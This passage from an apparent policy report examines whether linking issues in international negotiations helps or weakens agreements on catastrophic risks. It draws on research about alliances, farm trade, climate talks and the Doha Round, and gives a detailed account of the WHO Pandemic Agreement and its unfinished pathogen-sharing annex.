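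That distinction largely explains why the evidence in this dispute seems to conflict. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate two dangers 8 out of 10, because raising one rating doesn't lower the other. If Hoes and Gilardi had asked people to divide ten hours of a minister's time between the two, every hour added to one would have been taken from the other. Attention is more like the minister's hours, even for one person reading the news.

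Worry about familiar harms might even help people take an interest in a catastrophic risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. A broad message may therefore work better for campaigners than a narrow one. But the authors work for campaigning and policy organisations, and concern about losing a job to AI is not the same as support for rules on the most advanced models.

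Such public concern also does little for a subject at a crowded meeting. Voters in Bulgaria could become more worried about both pandemics and cancer, and their government could find more money for both. But if consultations on the two subjects ran at the same hour as a dispute over Gaza and a budget committee, a delegation of five would still have to decide which to miss or cover with one person.

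## Do package deals win support for the hardest subject?

Long agendas take more of small delegations' time, but they also give negotiators more to trade. In theory, a government can concede on one subject in exchange for a gain on another. It is harder to find out whether governments achieve more this way in practice, because failed negotiations leave little evidence and a treaty can pass easily if negotiators have already removed the substance from its most difficult part.

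### Alliances with and without a trade offer

Governments publish the treaties they sign but rarely keep good records of talks that broke down. A researcher needs to study the failed talks too to tell whether linking subjects helps, because signed treaties come only from negotiations that succeeded, with or without linked subjects.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. An existing database listed the signed alliances. For the failed talks, Poast searched diplomatic histories by A. J. P. Taylor, William Langer and others, and noted any offers of trade or aid. In 1877, for example, the British prime minister asked Austria-Hungary how much money it wanted for an alliance against Russia, but the talks failed. Trade offers are a good test of package deals because governments usually negotiate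 trade and alliances separately. If trade comes up in alliance talks, someone has probably added it to help make the deal.

Poast then matched each negotiation that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, based on features such as the size of the smallest army, the number of states and whether a major crisis was near. Offering trade raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

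Historians may also have failed to mention some trade offers, especially in talks that failed. Suppose they recorded ten talks with a trade offer, nine of them successful. If five more offers went unrecorded in failed talks, the true success rate is 9 out of 15, or 60 per cent instead of 90. Poast calculated that, under some modest assumptions about the missing offers, the effect could be at most 23 points.

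Both figures rest on few cases. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) covers 308 European alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in an alliance. Only 20 of the 308 included an economic offer, and 12 of those offers were about trade. If linkage were an easy way to reach agreement, governments would presumably have tried it more often. Poast suspects that drawbacks such as opposition at home to the trade concession put them off.

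The same article looked separately at the years before 1860, when trade offers seemed to lower the chance of agreement by 51 points. Poast warned against relying on so small a sample, but the result has a plausible explanation. A linked subject helps only if the other side wants it, and free-trade agreements became an accepted part of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies but refused when Britain asked it to open the colonies to British trade.

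Matching on measures such as army size cannot account for factors that were not measured. For example, two foreign ministers who already trusted each other might have been more likely both to sign an alliance and to add trade to it. Poast's 2013 article mentions a similar doubt among earlier sceptics of linkage, that governments add subjects only when agreement is already likely.

Poast's evidence on whether allies kept their promises is perhaps more relevant to catastrophic risk. He studied buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and are often invaded, so other states hesitate to promise to defend them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms for their own advantage less often. Alliances resemble agreements on catastrophic risk more than most treaties do, because they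 are promises to make sacrifices if a disaster comes. But these governments knew which neighbour might attack them, whereas nobody knows where the next pandemic will start.

### Farm trade, a subject with powerful opponents

Most of Poast's results concern whether governments signed an alliance, not whether a trade offer strengthened the military promise in it. Christina Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) came closer to measuring how far governments moved on the hardest subject. It studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade between 1970 and 1999.

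Farm trade is a hard subject because the farmers who would lose from imports are better organised than the shoppers who would gain. Davis argues that a package brings in a second group with something to lose. If car makers can get lower tariffs abroad only when their government also lets in foreign beef, they will lobby for beef imports.

*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), an earlier version of the research, describes 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU, most of them about a single product. Davis graded each outcome as no change, minor change (such as a larger import quota) or major change (such as replacing the quota with a tariff). She also scored how closely each negotiation linked farming to other sectors, from 0 to 3. Talks on farming alone scored 0, loosely linked talks on several sectors scored 1, and the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations (1973–1979) scored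 2. The Uruguay Round and formal complaints that covered both industry and farming scored 3.

A strong link made major change much more likely for both Japan and the EU. Davis took into account other explanations, such as American threats of sanctions, government budgets and economic growth.

The Tokyo Round also had a broad agenda, but its members could choose which of ten agreements to join. It greatly reduced tariffs on manufactured goods, while "agriculture was treated as a side issue", according to *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa's review of Davis's later book. In the Uruguay Round, governments had to accept or refuse the whole package. The United States said it could not sign without farm reform and offered to change some of its own farm programmes. In 1990 the Latin American delegations walked out of a meeting in Brussels because they saw no serious offer on farming. Putting farming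 on the agenda was not enough; governments also had to be willing to hold up the rest of the package for it.

Legal rulings could also open markets. Among the beef negotiations in Davis's data, Japan's largest change followed a formal complaint under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization.

| Where the beef talks took place | Change in Japan | Change in the EU |
|---|---|---|
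| Bilateral talks with the United States | Partial, twice | None |
| Tokyo Round | Partial | Partial |
| Formal complaint under trade rules | Large | None, twice |
| Uruguay Round | Partial | Large |

The rows are not exactly comparable, because both complaints against the EU concerned its ban on hormone-treated beef, while the large change in the Uruguay Round was a cut in export subsidies. Across all products, though, a ruling that a policy broke the rules was the most important factor for Japan but made no significant difference to the EU.

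The evidence for packages is less independent than 270 cases might suggest. About 47 of them were products in a single negotiation, the Uruguay Round, so other unusual features of that round could partly explain its results. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) cite Richard Steinberg's account that the "raw use of power" by the United States and the European Community finally closed the round. The two powers withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Governments also paid farmers to accept the result. Japan, for example, approved extra spending on rural areas when it ratified the agreement.

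### Who adds subjects and who removes them

Davis took the agenda of each negotiation as given, whereas Heather Elko McKibben asked who tries to change it. For *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014), McKibben watched the recorded sessions of the UN climate conferences in Bali (2007) and Copenhagen (2009) to see which states tried to add or remove subjects. In the web appendix, McKibben reports attempts to add a subject in about 21 per cent of cases and to remove one in about 11 per cent.

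McKibben also estimated how much room for a deal each agenda offered. If two states start at opposite ends of an issue scaled from 0 to 1, and one would accept anything up to 0.5 and the other anything down to 0.25, they could settle anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5. She averaged these overlaps across pairs of states and issues, judging each state's flexibility from what its delegates and coalition had said.

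Poor states exposed to climate change would suffer most without an agreement. They were less likely to add subjects when the agenda already offered more room for a deal, presumably because they did not want to endanger one. Large emitters, which would pay most under an agreement, were more likely to try to remove subjects in the same situation.

A shorter agenda can leave out the hardest subject instead of protecting it. At Copenhagen, Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, asked for a working group on a long-term agreement that would include binding emission cuts for developing countries. This was the most difficult subject, and Russia, the United States and Japan, which wanted fewer items, tried to remove it by merging the separate talks on long-term action into other discussions. A government that dislikes limits on its most advanced AI models could likewise call for a more focused summit and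 leave those limits out.

Package deals also had mixed results in the climate talks. Jepsen (2013), in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, examined 25 linkages in the three rounds that produced the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord. Linkage helped negotiators put packages together only when there were gains to trade, someone took the lead and the process was seen as legitimate. Even then, it made the bargaining less efficient than it could have been. Sceptics of linkage say it encourages governments to conceal what they would accept and to block progress on one subject to win concessions on another.

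### The Doha Round and the agreement that left it

Hostage-taking was a major reason for the failure of the WTO's next round, which began in Doha in 2001. The members kept the rule that nothing was final until they had agreed on everything, and each of more than 140 governments could block the result. In July 2008 ministers came close to agreement on 18 of 20 topics, but the talks collapsed over the nineteenth, a rule that would let poorer countries raise tariffs during a surge of farm imports. The round never recovered, and in 2015 ministers could not agree even to reaffirm it.

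By then the members had begun to take pieces out of the package. One was trade facilitation, or simpler and faster customs procedures. Ministers adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement in Bali in December 2013, and it came into force in February 2017. Poorer countries can choose when to apply many of its rules and can make some conditional on receiving help.

Bargaining continued after the separation. In July 2014 India blocked the next legal step because it wanted assurances about its public food stocks, and it gave way in November after getting them. Trade facilitation was also one of the easier subjects. Almost every country gains from faster customs clearance, even if its neighbours do nothing, and no group as powerful as the farmers opposed it. Limits on farm subsidies stayed unresolved, and governments that wanted them could no longer withhold agreement on trade facilitation to get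 them.

The members did settle one difficult question outside the package when they agreed in Nairobi in 2015 to end export subsidies for farm products. Most rich countries had already cut these subsidies heavily, so the agreement mainly kept the subsidies from coming back. In 2022 the WTO adopted a separate agreement on fishing subsidies, but postponed a decision on subsidies that help fleets grow too large.

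Laboratory safety may be more like customs procedures, because a country that improves its technicians' training protects its own people first. A separate agreement therefore looks like the better choice for such measures. A limit on the most advanced AI models would be more like farm subsidies, since it would impose large costs on a few companies that can fight it. It might make no progress on its own, and it might hold up the rest of a package that everyone had to accept.

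### Does wide membership weaken commitments?

Doha may also have failed because it had so many members, which critics of broad summits often treat as part of the same problem. Many researchers expect a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many members it has) and its depth (how much it demands of them).

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used a simple model to explain how adding members can weaken a treaty. Eleven states differ in how strict a pollution limit they want, and the treaty's members vote on a single limit for all. If all eleven join, they choose the limit that the sixth-strictest state prefers, but if only the five strictest join, they choose the tighter limit that the third-strictest prefers. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this result depends on giving every member the same limit.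 Real treaties often set different limits for different countries, as the Kyoto Protocol did for emissions.

In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. If the first four make a treaty without the fifth, the total falls to about 3.5. If all five join, it falls to about 2.2. The fifth state cuts its pollution only to 1.34, but three of the others gain enough from this to accept much deeper cuts, polluting 0.11 each instead of the 0.33 they would in the smaller group. The state that proposes the treaty pollutes slightly more than it would in the smaller group.

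The fifth state would still prefer to stay out of the treaty and benefit from the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that there is no treaty unless every invited state accepts. Actual treaties often come into force without some of the most important states.

Gilligan counts cuts to biological weapons stockpiles among the policies that also benefit countries outside a treaty. But setting different limits for different states works poorly for these weapons. Halving pollution removes roughly half the harm, whereas a single remaining weapons programme could still start an epidemic. If preventing that requires the same ban everywhere, the trade-off may return. Disease surveillance fits Gilligan's model better, since rich countries can do more of it than poor ones and every contribution helps.

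Treaty data are fairly encouraging for broad membership. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues related the number of countries that had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006 to what the treaty contained, allowing for how long it had been open.

| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
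| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | No significant effect |
| Enforcement | No significant effect |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Help for all members | +79% |
| Help for developing countries | +648% |
| Protects a global rather than a domestic resource | −45% |

By these estimates, a treaty with both specific targets and help for developing countries would attract about five times as many ratifications as one with neither (0.70 × 7.48). The figure for help is probably too high, because negotiators are most likely to include help when they already want the whole world to join. But the finding that help attracts ratifications fits the history of the Montreal Protocol, whose fund brought in China and India without adding an unrelated subject.

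Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may fail to deter governments from ratifying treaties because most of it is weak. They also acknowledge that the hardest problems may never reach a treaty, which Poast tried to account for by looking for failed talks. Treaties on global resources, the category closest to catastrophic risk, already attract far fewer ratifications.

A treaty can also become less effective as it gains members. Bearce and colleagues estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the GATT, or later the WTO, than their other characteristics would predict. Both bodies promoted trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect eventually became too small to distinguish from zero. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to decision by consensus, since every new member is one more government that can block new rules or their enforcement.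 Their measure of breadth leaves out the number of subjects, which they think is closer to depth. The result is therefore evidence against giving a hundred governments a veto, but it is little evidence about the effect of adding subjects such as jobs or culture to the agenda.

Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states have more varied aims when they make their first trade agreement together, which discourages deeper cooperation. They expect later agreements not to have this problem. If they are right, a first agreement on advanced AI would be harder to deepen than later ones.

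### Distant gains and missing lobbies

Poast's estimates give a rough idea of how much a package can weaken its hardest provision and still be worth having. In his data, about 59 per cent of all alliance talks succeeded. If a linked subject raised that to 95 per cent, a package would be worth having as long as its hardest provision kept at least 62 per cent of its strength. With the more cautious estimate of a 23-point increase, the provision would need to keep 72 per cent. Both thresholds are much higher than the one third in the earlier illustration, where a broad agenda tripled the chance of agreement. But subjects that rarely succeed alone have proportionally more to gain. If the same 36-point increase applied to an agreement with a 20 per cent chance, that chance would nearly triple.

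Nobody knows whether a package deal would win support for reducing catastrophic risks, because the gains are so different from those in subjects such as trade. Suppose an agreement on laboratory safety cut the yearly chance of a pandemic from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the pandemic would cost a country 500 billion dollars. The agreement would be worth 5 billion dollars a year to that country on average. A trade concession worth 1 billion dollars a year to its car makers is much less valuable, but the car makers would lobby for it because they would see the money in their accounts, while nobody receives a payment when a pandemic is avoided.

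That alone need not defeat a package. Japanese car makers had no interest in foreign beef either, but in Davis's account such companies could still come to support farm reform in the hope of their own gains. Offers of vaccine access or computing power might likewise win support for obligations on a catastrophic risk. If a country wanted advanced chips, its companies could press the government to accept safety rules in exchange.

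Potential supporters of a package deal would have to believe that it would be enforced. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* examines the positions of 32 American environmental groups on trade agreements with environmental provisions from 2002 to 2023. Groups with close ties to international organisations, which could help them spot violations and put pressure on offenders, tended to support the agreements. Others, such as the Sierra Club, stayed opposed even when the enforcement rules looked strong on paper. Violations of a safety rule may be harder to spot than illegal timber shipments, especially if they happen on a company's own computers.

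The larger difficulty is finding a government willing to block the package. The United States and the Latin American countries could refuse to sign without farm reform because their farmers expected to sell more abroad and would have punished them for giving in. A government that held back chip exports until buyers accepted safety rules would face complaints from its chip makers, and it is hard to name an industry that would support the government.

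## The Pandemic Agreement: prevention traded against access to vaccines

Some governments, mostly those of poorer countries, held up the whole WHO Pandemic Agreement over one issue, a fair share of vaccines and medicines. Richer countries mainly wanted more work on preventing outbreaks and detecting them early. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign it yet because governments have not settled the part about sharing.

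### What each side wanted

After COVID-19, several independent reviews recommended a new treaty on pandemics, and 26 world leaders and WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, backed the idea. In *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime*, Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham (2026) argue that the treaty lacked a clear common purpose from the start. High-income countries wanted more surveillance and prevention, to stop diseases from passing from animals to people and then spreading. Low- and middle-income countries wanted binding commitments on access to life-saving products. By mid-2021, high- and upper-middle-income countries had received 75 per cent of all COVID-19 vaccine doses, while low-income countries, with about 9 per cent of the world's population, had received 0.5 per cent.

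Poorer countries could trade samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens. Vaccine developers need one or the other, and these have to come from wherever the outbreak begins. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu viruses to WHO's laboratories because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive flu samples promise WHO vaccines or other benefits in return.

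Developing countries wanted a similar exchange for other dangerous pathogens. Under the proposed system, called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), states would share pathogen samples and genetic data and receive a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines.

Poorer countries could also offer or refuse prevention itself, as in the earlier example of a package deal, in which richer countries in effect traded vaccines for disease monitoring.

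### From the first drafts to adoption

A special session of the World Health Assembly set up a negotiating body in December 2021. IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement* reports 13 formal rounds of talks and many informal meetings. The ninth round, in March 2024, was supposed to be the last. Delegates began with a 29-page draft, and their amendments expanded it to more than 100 pages, according to Medical Xpress' *Last chance for global pandemic agreement talks* (2024). In April the Bureau, the small group of country representatives leading the talks, issued a new 23-page version. The Bureau called this text "consensus-ready" and wanted to bar further edits.

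The extra pages came from proposed amendments, so they reflect disagreement more than the number of subjects. To shorten the draft, the Bureau left some of the hardest details, including how PABS would work, for two more years of talks. A group of 22 non-governmental organisations urged countries not to postpone fair access. Doctors Without Borders complained that provisions on technology transfer and the fair allocation of stockpiles, among others, "have been diluted, deleted, or are still missing".

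The negotiators did not agree on the shorter draft in time for the Assembly of May 2024, which gave them up to another year. The same Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. A separate working group had negotiated the amendments over much of the same period.

The United States stopped taking part after President Trump announced in January 2025 that it would leave WHO. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, describe how the remaining countries finished the text in April. Negotiators first agreed on the outline of PABS, including a fixed share of production for WHO, and then on prevention. The last dispute was whether companies should ever have to share their manufacturing know-how. After a session of more than 24 hours and a three-day break, negotiators settled it with a footnote requiring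 any such transfer to be voluntary.

Negotiators reached agreement early on 16 April. The on-screen draft from WHO (2025), timed at 01:57 that morning, still included the reminder that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

A month later Slovakia unexpectedly asked for a vote in one of the Assembly's main committees. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, thought the agreement violated national sovereignty. The committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. Tedros had expressed only "cautious optimism" beforehand, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025). The vote shows broad but not quite universal support, since 59 of WHO's 194 members did not vote, some because they were absent and others because they had lost their voting rights by falling behind with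 their dues.

### What the agreement requires

Article 4 of the adopted text (WHO, 2025) requires each country to develop and carry out plans or other measures for preventing and detecting pandemics. These cover ten areas, including infections passing from animals to people, early detection in local communities, safe water, routine vaccination, infection control in hospitals and laboratory safety. The treaty's governing body, the Conference of the Parties, will write non-binding guidelines for this work.

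Article 5 concerns One Health, an approach that treats human, animal and environmental health together. Countries must take measures to identify and deal with the causes of pandemics where people, animals and the environment meet. They must also promote the approach in national policies and through joint training for groups such as doctors and vets. The agreement is the first binding international treaty to include a One Health approach.

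Article 12 sets up PABS and fixes its main benefit, but leaves most of the rules to an annex that states still have to negotiate. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease available to WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices.

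A participating company that made 100 million doses a month would therefore aim to provide 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. The rule applies only to manufacturers that sign a contract with WHO. If those companies made half the world's doses, WHO would have about a tenth of the total to distribute according to need. That could still be a large improvement for low-income countries, which had received one in every 200 doses by mid-2021.

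All parts of PABS must start at the same time, so countries would not have to begin sharing pathogens under the system before the benefits were in place.

| Article | Main duty | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 4, prevention | Adopt measures to prevent and detect pandemics | Depends on resources, national law and circumstances; common guidelines are not binding |
| 5, One Health | Promote human, animal and environmental health together | Each country takes the measures it "considers appropriate" |
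| 12, PABS | Share pathogens and the benefits from using them | Cannot operate without the annex; production share applies only to companies with a WHO contract |

### How the prevention duties lost force

The first drafts, from 2022 and early 2023, were much more demanding on prevention. In the collection by Greenup and colleagues, Ricardo Matute writes that they called for stringent plans across several sectors, with specific One Health obligations covering infections from animals and antimicrobial resistance. By mid-2023 negotiators were adding softer language and flexible clauses. Later drafts gave governments still more discretion and made the duties depend on their resources and laws.

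The third paragraph of Article 5 requires each country to take measures that promote human, animal and environmental health, but only those that the country itself "considers appropriate". The requirement also applies "in accordance with national and/or domestic law", takes national and regional contexts into account and is "subject to the availability of resources". A government that ran one training course a year could probably claim to comply.

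Developing countries objected to stricter wording for several reasons, according to Eccleston-Turner and colleagues. Monitoring people, animals and the environment together would be expensive, and rich countries had not given strong guarantees of money or technical help. Stricter food safety standards could hinder farm exports. Rules on wildlife could penalise Indigenous and local communities that eat it. Critics also saw a colonial pattern in demanding that poorer countries do this work largely to protect richer ones. More than 60 non-governmental organisations signed an open letter with similar objections.

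In the later stages of the negotiations, prevention also became a bargaining chip. Eccleston-Turner and colleagues argue that developing countries withheld agreement on prevention to get better terms on PABS. The tactic worked because prevention was the main priority for many developed countries, while both sides cared about PABS. Matute also had a strong impression that negotiators on both sides used prevention and PABS to force compromises.

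When states decided to put the details of PABS in an annex, the European Union insisted on one for prevention and One Health too, although it was probably unnecessary in practice. The adopted agreement has no annex on prevention and One Health.

Most of Article 4 and all of Article 5 were still unresolved at the final round. One country proposed deleting Article 5 because Article 4 already covered its content. In the last hours, Fleur Davies of Australia, who was leading this part of the talks, offered a compromise on both articles and on the definition of One Health. Developing countries accepted it, which helped negotiators agree on the rest of the text.

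Trading prevention against vaccine access was probably not the main reason for the weak wording. The language began to soften by mid-2023, before negotiators used prevention as a bargaining chip in the later stages of the talks. Developing countries would also have worried about cost and trade even if vaccines had never been on the agenda.

The parts that developing countries wanted also became weaker. Under Article 11, governments promote the transfer of manufacturing technology only "as mutually agreed" and make licences more available "where and as feasible". Most subjects seem to have been weakened together, as one might expect when nearly 200 governments try to agree on a binding text. If the long agenda had crowded out prevention in particular, the other subjects should have come out stronger.

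### The last equity provision

Earlier drafts dealt with fairness in several parts of the treaty. As negotiators removed or weakened those provisions, PABS became what Eccleston-Turner and colleagues call "all that is left for any semblance of equity", and governments became less willing to compromise on it.

Suppose a developing country would accept prevention duties in return for gains worth 6. An early draft might offer it 2 from technology transfer, 1 from shared stockpiles and 3 from PABS. Without the first two, the country would need all 6 from PABS, so the vaccine companies would have to give up twice as much there.

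Removing the other contested provisions simplified the talks, but it left fewer ways to satisfy poorer countries and put more pressure on the hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). That is a problem for people who want shorter agendas. PABS might have been almost as difficult anyway, though, because it affects large companies' patents and profits, and rich countries wanted from the start to protect their industry.

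### An agreement nobody can sign

Under Article 31, countries can sign the agreement only after the Assembly has adopted the PABS annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to come into force. Requiring the annex first protects developing countries, because rich countries could otherwise have brought the prevention duties into force and then lost interest in PABS, having already got what they wanted.

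But the same condition delays the rest of the agreement, including the articles on health workers and medicines regulators. In the collection by Greenup and colleagues, the lawyer Gian Luca Burci warned that PABS should not hold the agreement "hostage" indefinitely. The Assembly's resolution urges countries to apply the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic emergency begins before it takes effect. That may encourage some cooperation but does not oblige any company to set doses aside.

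The working group on the annex was supposed to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2026. In February 2026, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues saw little sign that it would, because the two sides had hardly moved in four years. The deadline passed without agreement. In November 2026, member states committed again to finishing, this time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

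The remaining disputes are partly technical. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported some progress in September on which pathogens the system would cover. Members were moving towards a list of known pathogens plus criteria for new ones, but still disagreed about whether the definition should "include" these two groups or be "comprised of" them. Many developing countries preferred the second wording because it would clearly limit what they had to share.

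Countries also disagree about what a government must do when it finds a dangerous pathogen. Developed countries in particular want it to tell WHO within 24 hours and then provide samples and genetic data on request. The EU worries that a country might keep quiet about a pathogen because it posed no active risk. Others reply that scientists may find a virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody, and that governments should assess the risk before reporting it. PABS is therefore partly about early warning, which rich countries also wanted from the prevention articles.

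Countries also disagree about when benefit-sharing should begin. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause a serious international outbreak short of a pandemic, but do not want to commit to sharing medical products at that stage. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that countries could not accept a legal duty to share samples and data unless benefits began in the early stages.

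Countries also disagree about who should control the samples and data. The African group proposed a "federated model" in which countries or regions would keep the material themselves (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). To get access, a manufacturer would have to accept the terms of the country or regional body concerned and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

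The exchange assumes that companies need the system to get pathogens. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts this because scientists share material outside any single system and companies can get pathogens from other sources. Tying access to benefits could also slow the scientific cooperation needed to develop vaccines. Love would instead require manufacturers to share benefits when they apply for permission to sell a pandemic product. Governments have more reliable power over companies at that point, and nobody would have to prove which sample or sequence a company had used.

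Pakistan, speaking for countries in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, rejected part of this reasoning at the November talks. It argued that finding a sequence somewhere does not guarantee timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return. Love's plan could meet that concern if the sales rules guaranteed the same doses. But developing countries would have to trust governments with large vaccine industries to enforce those rules, and they would lose some control over the pathogens they now use as leverage.

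Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the original talks, warned in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that the diplomats and health experts involved from the beginning would move on during a long delay. In November the working group's co-chair announced that Amprou would return to help lead the annex talks.

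The tobacco control treaty, the only earlier convention that WHO's members have adopted under the same article of its constitution, took 21 months from adoption to enter into force, and it needed only 40 ratifications. If the vote in May 2027 succeeds and ratification moves at the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would come into force in early 2029, more than seven years after talks began.

### The UN declaration of October 2026

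The United Nations' July 2026 draft declaration on pandemics, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), welcomed the Pandemic Agreement and looked forward to a "timely conclusion" of the annex talks. It also addressed universal health coverage, finance for development and human rights. Leaders had planned to approve the declaration by consensus in New York on 25 September.

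According to Fletcher (2026), in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*, the United States objected to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to references to the unfinished PABS talks. Italy had concerns about sovereignty and undefined terms such as "infodemic management". The EU supported the overall aim but disliked language on compulsory licensing, which lets a government allow other companies to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent.

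The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. Fletcher had expected that the declaration might have to wait for a vote before the end of the session in December.

The vote is consistent with both sides of the dispute over broad agendas. Most of the world supported a text that tied pandemics to fairness and development, but those additions also gave the United States one of its two stated reasons to refuse. The declaration is not binding, so governments could support it without paying anything or accepting a new duty. The vote is therefore weak evidence about whether a broad agenda can get firm commitments on prevention.

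### Other reasons for the difficulties

The American withdrawal is another possible explanation, but the two sides had reached deadlock long before it, and some observers thought the absence of the United States made the other delegations more constructive in 2025. The withdrawal did damage the prospects for carrying out the agreement. Article 4 relies on WHO to arrange technical help for developing countries, and its budget for 2026–27 is 4.2 billion dollars, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly why multilateralism needs more solidarity*. Burci noted that this was substantially less than WHO had first expected.

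Distrust over vaccine hoarding probably did more to harden positions. Ellen 't Hoen, another contributor to the collection by Greenup and colleagues, recalls that some rich countries bought far more doses than their people needed. In 2020, WHO set up a pool for sharing the technology to make COVID-19 products, but manufacturers turned away from it once vaccines existed. India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend some patent rules, and almost two years later its members agreed on a decision that mostly restated their existing rights.

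After that, developing countries had good reason to insist on legally binding contracts and to refuse to sign before seeing the annex. Distrust was therefore a large part of why they linked prevention to vaccine access, and a separate prevention treaty would not have removed that distrust.

The international agencies also disagreed among themselves. One Health involves WHO, the UN's food and environment agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health. According to Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, the food agency in particular was uncomfortable with WHO leading talks on a subject that reached so far beyond human medicine, and the agencies lobbied for recognition of their own roles. Ministries in many countries reportedly had similar disputes. These disputes may be why the treaty refers only to "other relevant intergovernmental organizations", while the resolution that adopted it names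 WHO's three partners.

That friction came from prevention itself. Stopping animal infections from spreading to people involves farms, food markets and forests, so even a treaty without vaccine provisions would have required several ministries and agencies to cooperate.

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the dispute between the United States and China over the origins of COVID-19 made compromise even harder. These conflicts would have remained even if the treaty had covered fewer subjects.

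### Would a narrower treaty have done better?

Supporters of broad agendas can point out that the talks still produced an agreement. WHO's members agreed on the text with no votes against it, and it includes the first binding One Health provisions and a promised share of vaccine production. Amprou thought a less ambitious agreement was better than nothing because countries could build on it later.

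The talks also gave poorer countries some influence despite their small teams. According to Health Policy Watch, Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, said on a podcast that some countries brought 20 to 25 experts while African countries might have one or two. The 47 countries of the African group pooled their expertise and took common positions. They would have had much less reason to do this for a treaty that only gave them more work.

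A treaty on prevention alone would have needed the support of two thirds of the Assembly's voting members, many of which found the proposed duties too expensive. Those countries could have refused it, or accepted it with the same qualifications. It might have succeeded if rich countries had offered money instead of vaccines, as they did in the ozone treaty. Guaranteed funds for laboratories and animal health services would have answered the objection about cost. Donors set up a separate Pandemic Fund in 2022, but its grants depend on what they choose to give.

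The amendments to the International Health Regulations are the best evidence for a separate track. Their working group finished in 2024, and they took effect for most countries in September 2025, when the Pandemic Agreement was not yet open for signature. But the group was revising rules that nearly every country had already accepted, which is easier than writing a new treaty. The amendments also offered poorer countries something, including a mechanism to help find money for the work, so they were a smaller package rather than a text on surveillance alone.

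Critics of linkage have a stronger case on the delay than on the wording. Negotiators had agreed on the prevention articles by April 2025, and only the missing annex legally prevents the agreement from opening for signature. If the Assembly had allowed countries to sign without it, some might already have ratified. But many developing countries would probably have stayed out, and Articles 4 and 5 matter most where new diseases are likely to emerge.

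The Assembly's resolution includes no plan for what to do if the talks fail again in 2027. The Assembly could try to remove the condition on signature, but developing countries would then lose their main guarantee that rich countries will settle the terms for sharing vaccines.

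## Biosecurity in a broad health body and in a narrow weapons treaty

A pandemic could start if a laboratory technician carried an infection home, a thief sold a sample, or a government or terrorist group released a disease on purpose. Governments deal with these dangers through both the World Health Organization (WHO), which covers almost every subject in health, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which covers only biological weapons. If long agendas crowd out rare dangers, the BWC should have produced stronger measures than WHO.

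### Disease "irrespective of origin or source"

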